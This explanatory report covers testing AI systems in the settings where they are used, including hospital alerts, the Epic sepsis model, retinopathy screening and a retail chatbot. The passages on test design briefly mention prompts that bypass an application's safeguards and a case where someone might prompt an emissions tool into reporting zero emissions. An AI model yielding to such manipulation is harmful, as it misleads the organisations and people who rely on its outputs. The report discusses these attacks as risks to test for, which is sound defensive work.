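# Testing AI systems in the settings where they are used, and sharing responsibility for how they work

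## What is user-context testing, and who takes part in it?

User-context testing means evaluating an AI system in a particular setting where people will use it, or in a close imitation of that setting. A hospital that buys software for predicting which patients will get worse can run it on data from its own past patients, connect it to the hospital's record system and watch how nurses respond to the warnings. The company that made the software has usually tested it already, but on other patients and perhaps in other hospitals. Good results from those tests are a reason to try the product, but they do not establish that it will work on this hospital's wards.

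User-context testing is older than AI. Buyers of machinery and software have long used acceptance tests to decide, against criteria agreed in advance, whether a product may go into use. Armed forces run operational tests, in which ordinary units rather than the manufacturer's engineers use new equipment in conditions close to those of service. Much of the vocabulary comes from usability testing. Writing about office display terminals, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1998) stressed that a product's usability depends on the circumstances in which it is used.

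### Models, systems and systems in use

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a large language model or a risk predictor. An AI system is the whole product built around the model, including its data feeds, instructions, filters, tools and screens. The same weakness can look different at the two levels. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AISI, 2026) gives the example of fabricated content. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy. A chatbot with the power to act may also pay the wrong refund or report an action that never took place.

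An AI system can perform poorly even when its components perform well separately. Researchers at Microsoft built the PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is around them. It combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had earlier scored above 90% accuracy. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* reports that the whole system recognised only 10% of people on realistic data, in which they did not always face the camera. The comparison does not separate the effect of harder images from the effect of the models depending on each other, but a system in a real setting faces both.

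A system in use also differs because the user reacts to it. When the glasses missed someone because the child's head was pointed at the person's chest instead of their face, the child could respond to the feedback by looking up, which corrected the error. Users were baffled, however, when the glasses announced people who had already left. Microsoft's team concluded that it should concentrate on these false announcements, even though they count the same as misses in a simple tally of errors.

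Most evaluations have tested AI models on their own. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told a workshop in June 2024 that a review of evaluation practice had found mainly tests of technical artefacts in isolation, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Two years after the workshop, Singapore AISI said a large share of evaluation research was still at the model level.

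### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes both ideas from ISO's quality-management vocabulary in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) and gives an example of each. A software provider seeks verification that its product meets a client's specifications. An organisation buying a system validates that the system meets its business needs.

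Suppose the specification for a hospital alert requires a new risk score within five minutes of every new set of vital signs. An engineer can confirm that in an office, with invented patients. But if a ward takes vital signs only every eight hours at night, the alert may meet its specification and still come too late to help anyone. Finding that out requires knowledge of the ward, which is why NIST makes knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements a condition of validation but not of verification.

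One party rarely has all of that knowledge. NIST observes that the developer of a model understands it deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. The end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. Much of the difficulty in sharing responsibility for AI systems comes from this split.

"Validation" and "testing" can cause confusion because both have narrow technical meanings. In machine learning, "model validation" means assessing a newly trained model on a dataset set aside for the purpose (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, 2024). A vendor who calls a model "validated" may mean only that, while a buyer may think it means much more. NIST reserves "testing" for a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, which it treats as one of several evaluation methods. User-context testing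 uses the word more loosely, to include interviews, observation and surveys as well. None of this usage is settled, and at the end of July 2026 NIST still listed its testing standard as a draft outline.

### Context of use

In the glossary to its report on the ARIA pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) defines context as a combination of users, goals, tasks and resources with the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environments in which people use a system. Context may also include the system's dependence on other systems. NIST bases this definition on ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which defines "context of use" in nearly the same terms. The 1998 edition listed users, tasks, equipment, and the physical and social environments, so the newer wording gives more weight to people's goals and to how their organisation works.

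On a hospital ward, the users are nurses and doctors, and their goal is to notice early when a patient is getting worse. Their tasks include measuring vital signs and deciding whether to call for help, and staff time is one of their resources. The record software is part of the technical environment, and the rule about who may summon the intensive care team is part of the organisational environment. A night shift with half the staff may count as a separate context, even though the building and the software are the same. ISO also has a draft standard format, ISO 25063, for recording these details, with headings for user groups, their responsibilities, their tasks and each kind of environment.

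The definition comes from ergonomics, the study of people at work with equipment, and it does not name the people or records about which an AI system makes predictions. Anyone who describes a context of use for an AI system has to add them. A hospital's patients, for example, do not use the alert, but a change in the mix of patients can matter as much as a change of nurses.

Two further points from the 2018 standard apply well to testing AI systems. ISO treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, so a claim about usability is incomplete unless it specifies the users, the goals and the setting. ISO also prefers the term "use error" to "user error", because "user error" blames the user before anyone has looked at the screen, the task or the surroundings.

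The ARIA pilot illustrates on a small scale how much results can depend on who is asking. NIST tested applications with preset prompts and with field testers pursuing ordinary aims, and scored the risk of invalid or unreliable output from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. An application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on the preset prompts and 4.29 with field testers. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the preset prompts and 2.80 with field testers. These are single applications in a pilot, and the preset meal prompts were few and sometimes odd (one asked for burgers "the more raw, the better"). Still, if the field sessions are the better guide to use, the preset prompts understated the risk for the television application and overstated it for the meal planner.

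### The parties

The developer builds the model or the system. The integrator configures an AI component and connects it to other software and to a work process. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority. End users work with its outputs or give it instructions. Affected people experience the consequences of the system's use but, as NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* notes, do not necessarily interact with it. These descriptions are based on the work each party does; the legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer" divide the roles somewhat differently.

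*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), a study of AI in decisions to resort to force, argues that research and public debate concentrate on developers and end users and give integrators the least attention. It sorts people by function, not job title, so a lawyer or an interface designer may do development work, integration work or both, and a few experienced people belong to all three groups. One of its examples involves no AI. In 2025, senior US officials discussed a planned military operation in a Signal chat to which one of them had inadvertently added a journalist. Signal's encryption worked, but an automatic contact suggestion had stored the wrong number on an official's phone. Müller and colleagues believe that trained integrators would have caught the danger beforehand. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one, but the case does show that a sound product can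 fail in a setting nobody has prepared it for.

Smaller organisations seldom employ anyone with the title of integrator. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which deals with small and medium-sized companies, describes the integrator as someone who gets staff to accept the system and gets the system to do its job safely in their daily work. The integrator maps the existing software, builds test cases, samples outputs and reviews times when staff override the system. Employees who do this work under other titles form the organisation's integration function.

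One organisation may hold several roles. Xia and colleagues note that an organisation using AI can also be its deployer, and ISO's guidance on AI applications, as summarised in CMS's *New International Standard for AI Application, Development and Use (ISO/IEC 5339:2024)*, allows for a supplier that takes part in both production and deployment. A hospital that trains its own risk predictor is developer, integrator and deployer at once. It knows its wards better than any vendor could, but it is also evaluating its own work. NIST would ideally have one group of people test and evaluate a system and another verify and validate it, so such a hospital has to divide these tasks among its own staff.

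### Two running examples

From here on, this report uses two systems as examples. The first is a hospital alert that warns when a patient is deteriorating. One real product of this kind is eCART, from the company AgileMD. CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, an entry in a public registry of health AI, describes its function as giving trained medical professionals early warning of death or transfer to intensive care among ward patients aged 18 or over. The system displays a score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk, according to the clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-software firm. The scale is based on specificity, the share of cases without deterioration that a threshold correctly leaves unflagged. A threshold of 93 should therefore leave about 93 in 100 such cases unflagged, at least among patients like those the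 developer measured.

The other is a customer-service assistant that a retailer builds on a language model from an outside company. The retailer's technical staff, or a firm it hires, write the assistant's instructions and connect it to the order database, the returns policy and a tool that issues refunds.

| | Hospital deterioration alert | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Warn ward staff early about adults at risk of death or transfer to intensive care | Answer questions about orders and returns from the retailer's own policies, issue small refunds, pass the rest to staff |
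| Developer | The company that sells the alert | The AI company, for the model; whoever builds the assistant, for the system |
| Integrator | The hospital's informatics staff, with the supplier of its record software | The retailer's technical staff or a hired software firm |
| Deployer | The hospital | The retailer |
| End users | Nurses and physicians | Customers, and the staff who take over conversations |
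| Affected people | Patients and their families | Customers, including those whose orders the assistant handles wrongly |

The examples differ in who has to judge the AI's output, which matters for testing. A patient on the ward never sees the alert and relies on a professional to judge it. The retailer's customer is both end user and affected person, has had no training, and usually cannot check the answer against the company's records.

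### Who states the intended function

The developer of a specialised product states its intended function, and the developer's evidence concerns that function. For eCART, Innolitics lists developer data from 1,769,461 past admissions and a further 205,946 in a later prospective validation, both from three health systems. These data do not directly support a hospital's use of the score in its children's ward or in deciding who can safely leave intensive care.

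When a deployer wants to use a system for a purpose other than the one the developer stated, it can narrow its plans or ask the developer to test the new use and extend the stated purpose. It can also validate the new use itself, taking on work and responsibility that the developer never accepted. Deployers have less freedom with medical products. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Testing of the AI system* explains that a device with the European CE safety mark has a defined purpose, and that a healthcare organisation must follow the manufacturer's instructions before putting it into use.

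Some mismatches are harder to see, as when the alert's developer promises a prediction but the hospital wants fewer deaths. If the alert mostly picks out patients whom the doctors were about to move to intensive care anyway, its predictions are accurate but the hospital gains little. Each party can truthfully say that its own description of what the alert is supposed to do is right.

The developer of the general-purpose model behind the customer-service assistant has not specified how it should handle refunds, so the retailer has to write down the assistant's intended function, including what it must refuse or hand over. Without that document, testers have nothing to validate the assistant against. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said at the National Academies workshop that assessments must always start from a system's intended purpose. The Norwegian Directorate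 of Health advises organisations to include the tests, each party's responsibilities and the errors they will accept in their agreement with the vendor. This at least reveals any disagreement about purpose before anyone depends on the system.

### Where it falls in the sequence

User-context testing makes up the later part of a longer sequence of tests, though NIST wants checks of assumptions about the intended setting to begin at the design stage. The developer tests the model and then the system. Integration tests follow, and *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) classifies them by whether they cover links among components, between a system and its environment, or between several AI systems. In *Integrate*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants government agencies to test a system against its intended purpose before connecting it, so that a faulty system does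 not contaminate the business environment. The Norwegian Directorate of Health calls for tests of the system and its whole environment after connection. A careful deployer runs both kinds of test. Trials with users come next, often on prepared cases, followed by live trials. These may begin with a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but the people making the decisions cannot see its outputs. After launch, monitoring checks for drift, a change over time in the data, the system or its use that alters performance. The order is not strict. For example, a new version of the language model can require the retailer to repeat its integration tests at a time it did not choose.

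## Why can a system pass its developer's tests and still fail where it is used?

A developer's test measures how a system performs on one set of cases that particular people recorded, with their own equipment and working practices. Several of these usually differ where the system is deployed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, lists differences in how common a disease is, who gets referred, how staff code diagnoses, and which scanners and record systems they use. It treats the resulting loss of performance as expected. A system can also fail because of faulty connections to other software, misunderstandings in its use, or later drift. But the causes below can make a correctly installed system fail on its first day, even if everyone uses it as intended.

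### A different mix of cases

An accuracy figure is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose the hospital alert catches 90% of patients who deteriorate from an infection but only 50% of those who deteriorate from internal bleeding (both figures are invented). If three quarters of the deteriorating patients in the developer's tests had infections and the rest had internal bleeding, the alert's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, was 80%. In a surgical hospital with the opposite proportions, it would be 60%, even though the alert detects each condition as well as it did in the tests.

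Age has a similar effect on Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software could not grade 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. A clinic with mostly elderly patients should therefore expect a much higher share of photographs the software cannot grade than the overall figure.

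### A different frequency of the target event

Even if an alert detects deterioration equally well everywhere, the share of its warnings that are correct depends on how often patients deteriorate. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of those who remain stable. The table compares how such an alert performs in two groups of 1,000 patients.

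| | 10% deteriorate | 2% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients who remain stable | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

Nurses in the first group find a deteriorating patient behind almost every second alert, and in the second group behind one in seven. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If *p* is the proportion of patients who deteriorate, it equals

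sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Using odds is a quicker way to get the same answer. An alert multiplies the odds of deterioration by the sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate, here 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, a probability of 14%.

A developer who measured the alert in the first group could truthfully advertise that 47% of its warnings are correct. For a buyer with the second group of patients, that percentage would be less than a third as high. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also tend to change between hospitals, so the calculation shows only one of several effects.

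### Different records and equipment

A risk predictor can use only what staff have measured and entered. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second version of the model needs a blood count result to give reliable scores during a patient's first hour in hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined this version at four US health systems. At one, 9.8% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis within that first hour with no blood count available, and at another 30.1% did. These patients had no usable score before their sepsis began. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood.

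Cameras cause similar problems. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed a retinopathy grader, now a Zeiss product, on hospital photographs that experts took with fixed cameras after widening patients' pupils with drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* evaluated it on 20,489 eyes in India, photographed by field workers who went from house to house with handheld cameras and used no drops. The grader identified 63% of the eyes with disease that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged for referral needed it. The camera, the operators, the drops and the population all changed together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. A house-to-house survey presumably also includes many healthy eyes, which would lower the 30% figure through the frequency effect.

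The same problem can arise when the customer-service assistant uses a retailer's data. If the order database marks a parcel as "delivered" when it reaches the local depot, the assistant will tell customers who are still waiting that their parcels have arrived. The language model has read the record correctly, but nobody has given it the company's definition of "delivered".

### A different working process

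Training data often contain traces of work people did before the data were recorded. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was an excellent predictor in the developer's data and in any test set drawn from the same data. If a clinic uses the model before a doctor has examined the lesion, the ink it relied on will be missing.

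Epic's first sepsis model had a related weakness, because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. The order may help a model score well on past records, but a warning that depends on it comes too late for the doctor to learn much from it.

### Underspecification

In all these cases something about the setting has changed. D'Amour and colleagues describe another problem, underspecification, which comes from training. Developers usually judge a model by its average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. Training is underspecified when it could produce many different models with almost the same low average error. Some of these models may rely on signs of disease and others on quirks of the camera. The test cannot distinguish them because both approaches work on the test cases. Which model the developer gets may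 depend on the random numbers used to start training.

To demonstrate this, the researchers trained ten copies of a retinopathy model that differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training. They tested all ten on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller sample could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two of the copies on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Their calibration looked nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but markedly different on the unfamiliar one.

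Outside medicine, too, versions of a model that scored almost the same on a standard test have differed more on other measures. Fifty versions of an image classifier averaged 75.9% on a standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the images were heavily pixelated, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. In another experiment, 100 versions of a language model identified which person a pronoun referred to with accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. Their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied far more. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

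Identically trained copies of a system performed differently from one another in a new setting. If the setting were simply harder, they should all have gotten worse in the same way. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own successful test covers a retrained version of the product, even when the vendor reports the same score for both.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Its main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen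 patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. With an alert triggered by a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other 843 cases were flagged correctly, so 12% of alerts were correct. An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%, roughly doubling the odds (the invented alert above multiplied them by eight). Warnings are most useful for patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given them antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of these patients.

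In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the study's results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh attributed the disagreement to how sepsis and its onset are defined, and did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. A hospital that wants early warnings has good reason to prefer the Michigan team's definition.

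The model also performed poorly in some studies outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all of the variation between the results (99.7%) was due to differences between the studies rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in individual studies ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because the results vary so much, the average is of little use to any particular hospital.

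Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model that is trained locally and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic says that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

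### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy every year, but had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's software could identify signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

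For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software, visiting over eight months. To protect its accuracy, the software rejected images below a certain quality instead of grading them. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of their images were rejected, MIT Technology Review reported. After a rejection, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they lost time retaking or editing photographs. They also had to upload the images over slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had managed only ten in the first two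 hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the software also helped nurses, who could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede's team changed the study's rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary trips.

The software seems to have read usable images well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked the images found 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. Beede did her fieldwork alongside a study of the software's performance, apparently this one. If so, the software was matching specialists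 while patients were queuing and making needless trips.

Google has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand, which are to seek local approval and aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. About 1 million are planned for Thailand, according to Jackie Wang of Google Thailand in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025).

### Validation studies from 2025 and 2026

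The 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model is among the most informative recent tests because it applied one method to 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) contributed patients from large referral hospitals, Emory from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth from a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of ability to pay. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

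| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

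The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its results were broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the threshold that suited one hospital did not suit another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. The mix of cases partly explains this, since sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. A buyer also cannot judge how reliable the alerts will be from the frequency of sepsis alone. In the table, MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct because the model raised so few false alarms there.

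Wong and colleagues point out that all four sites had tuned the model on their own past patients before using it. The results therefore don't show how an untuned copy would perform. Staff were also acting on the alerts during the study, which may have led them to order more of the tests and antibiotics that counted towards a sepsis diagnosis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

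Some systems perform nearly as well in use as in their developers' tests. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions had a pooled AUROC of 0.70 in five outside studies, compared with the company's own 0.73. Google's retinopathy software did even better in India, where it had screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant and colleagues drew random samples of photographs from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, and US ophthalmologists graded 4,537 of them. Among gradable photographs, the software caught 97.0% of severe cases, with a specificity of 96.4%. It rated the four cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still received referrals. Only 3.7% of the gradable photographs showed severe disease, and 50.7% of the software's severe ratings were correct, almost exactly the share given by the formula above.

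Several things favored a good result here. Google had developed the software partly on images from three Indian hospital datasets, most of the researchers had ties to Google or its sister company Verily, and the analysis left out photographs on which the graders could not agree. Image quality was still a problem. The software rated 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and each such result led to a referral.

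Outside medicine, the published evidence is thinner, and much of it concerns systems that organisations adopted without a proper local test. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes voice recognition meant to catch fraud in the English tests the UK required of some immigrants in 2014. The government did not understand how often the software made mistakes, and poorly trained employees checked the recordings it flagged. Officials cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. Even knowing the error rate would not have been enough to judge the flags, because the share of flagged applicants who had cheated also depended on how common cheating was.

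### Would a more capable model make local testing unnecessary?

Most of the systems above are narrow predictors, and some are old. A critic could reasonably say that their failures reveal little about today's general-purpose models, which learn from far more varied data and cope much better with unfamiliar inputs. Some evidence supports this view. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports that, on one hospital dataset from outside the development site, deep-learning models had AUROCs of about 0.96 for predictions at the shortest time horizon, while two simpler models scored 0.69 and 0.63. In the image-recognition experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger model got 52% right on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with 26% for a smaller one.

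More capable models should therefore reduce the failures that come from an unfamiliar mix of cases or from imperfect equipment. A better retinopathy model might read many of the dark photographs that the Thai clinics' software rejected, and a better language model will understand badly typed complaints more often. But the improvement is uneven. At another hospital in the kidney study, two deep-learning models scored 0.91 and 0.82 on the same short-range task. Underspecification also persisted in the larger image model, whose copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. None of these studies tested one of the latest general models across several organisations, so it is unclear whether this holds for them.

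Even a very capable model is subject to the frequency effect unless it makes almost no false alarms. In the group where 2% of patients deteriorate, with the same sensitivity of 80%, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for 47% of alerts to be correct. A model might achieve that, but the hospital would have to check its own patients to find out. A capable model could also adjust its threshold to a ward's rate of deterioration, but only if someone had measured that rate.

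A better model cannot recover information that nobody recorded, such as a blood count that the laboratory has not yet run. It also cannot settle whether a hospital should date sepsis from the first symptoms or from the first antibiotic, speed up a clinic's internet connection, or provide a nurse to answer the alert. Strong results from tests without users can also mislead. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported that chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory did much worse when members of the public asked them for help.

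The objection is most persuasive for tasks where the input contains everything needed and the right answer is the same everywhere. A retailer that uses a strong model to translate customers' messages probably needs only a brief check. An assistant that handles refunds needs more testing, because the right answer depends on the retailer's policy, its order records and what its staff do with the cases the assistant hands over.

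## How is a test designed for one particular setting?

To design a test, someone has to decide what could go wrong in the setting, which cases would reveal it, how to grade the results and what score is good enough. Metrics are easy to find, but a metric is only useful if it helps answer a question that somebody in the organisation needs answered, so the work starts with the people there.

### Context specification

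Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how to turn people's loosely worded concerns into things testers can measure. They argue that organisations that skip this step often misread their results and may credit or blame the model for effects that come from staff workload or incentives.

The team first finds out who is involved, what the system is for, what limits staff work under and which rules apply, and gathers any existing documents and logs. It then collects concerns through interviews, workshops and surveys, groups them, and defines each one as a construct. A construct is a named property, such as over-reliance, that testers can measure through indicators because nobody can observe it directly. A language model can help by extracting policies from the documents, but these seldom mention informal workarounds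 or time pressure, so the team also has to talk to staff.

The main output is a Context Brief. It records the people and their roles, the steps of the work, the points where someone makes a decision, and how the system's behaviour could lead to good or bad outcomes. It also lists the open questions and whether testers can settle each one on a computer or have to watch the system in use.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary rail operator that has 1,000 employees and recruits operations controllers in 20 regions. The operator plans to buy a tool that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. The table shows how concerns lead to indicators. The concerns, the constructs and the indicator for over-reliance are from Holmes and colleagues, and the other indicators are examples added here.

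| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff minutes per shortlisted applicant, including corrections |
| Are employees relying on it too much and losing skills? | Over-reliance | How often staff override a ranking, and in which direction |
| Is liability shifting to frontline workers? | Accountability | Share of decisions with a record of who accepted or changed the ranking |
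| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified applicants from different groups |

The brief also describes how harm might occur. Busy recruiters may trust the top of the list by default, or read the chatbot's summary before the application and judge the applicant by it. A test of ranking accuracy would not detect either habit. The operator would have to observe recruiters at work, or at least record what they opened first.

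This example is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues say the method still needs trials in real deployments, with limited time and staff. They also expect some organisations to lack the necessary skills or to have incomplete and outdated documents. A US government draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), follows the same order in its four-stage method for building a customised assessment. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, explains that organisations first state their objectives and then decide what to measure.

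### Choosing the risks to test

A brief will usually contain more concerns than the organisation can test. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers a way to shorten the list for applications built on language models. It covers five common risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that bypass the application's safeguards.

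IMDA's procedure is to list the main ways people will use the application, check which risks apply to each, and keep the risks with serious consequences. A medical chatbot for hospital staff might summarise patients' histories and advise on how urgently they need care. The summaries could omit or invent a condition, and the advice could be wrong or consistently recommend less care for some groups of patients. Leaks and deliberate attacks are a smaller concern if only staff can use the chatbot, though IMDA would still run a few simple tests for them.

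The risks can also be specific to the business. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, realised that someone might try to prompt the system into reporting zero emissions.

A risk deserves more testing if the public can use the application, if it is connected to other systems, if it acts without a person's approval, or if it produces more output than anyone can review. The retailer's customer-service assistant meets most of these conditions. It can also move money, and since IMDA wrote its guidelines for applications that generate text, the retailer has to add wrongful refunds to the list itself. (Agents that carry out longer tasks need further kinds of test.)

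An organisation can instead begin with a full regulatory list of risks and rate each one. IMDA considers this slower but more reassuring when the stakes are high. Most of the five risks are irrelevant to the hospital alert. The hospital would use its own past records as test cases to check for missed patients, false alarms and warnings that come too late.

### Building the cases

Singapore AISI recommends mapping all the topics, types of failure and levels of difficulty before deciding how many cases to include for each. The cases should also reflect how people ask questions. Some customers type three misspelt words, and others tell a long story with the question in the middle.

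Old customer chats are probably the retailer's best source of test data, once someone has removed the personal details. But AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), which describes a pilot in Singapore, warns that nobody has the right test data ready. A common remedy is to write a small set of good cases and have a language model produce variations. Experts then need to compare the variations with real logs, because artificial customers tend to be too polite and clear.

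Test cases with deliberate faults are useful too. To test a tool that summarises alerts about possible money laundering, the testing company Resaro used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values and contradictory numbers.

A good test set also includes requests that the system should refuse, and the most informative ones are close to the work it is meant to do. IMDA suggests asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or to cancel someone else's ticket. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, tests a related ability by removing facts from the system's reference material one at a time and checking whether the model still tries to answer.

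Public collections of test prompts save work, but they miss risks specific to a setting. The British company Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages for scams. Advai began with public collections, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another. It also used 386 prompts written by people, because the public ones could not fully reflect the misinformation that circulates on WhatsApp.

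Each test case needs an expected answer, or at least criteria for an acceptable one. Writing these can be the most useful part of the exercise because it can reveal problems that no language model can solve, such as two of a retailer's employees disagreeing about whether a 14-day return period starts at purchase or at delivery.

The mix of cases affects the overall score, as it did for the hospital alert. Testers often include extra difficult cases, so they should report each group separately and weight the groups by their real frequency before giving an overall score. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of delivery questions and 70% of refund disputes acceptably. If four fifths of real conversations are about deliveries and the rest are about refund disputes, the weighted score is 90%, even if the test had equal numbers of each.
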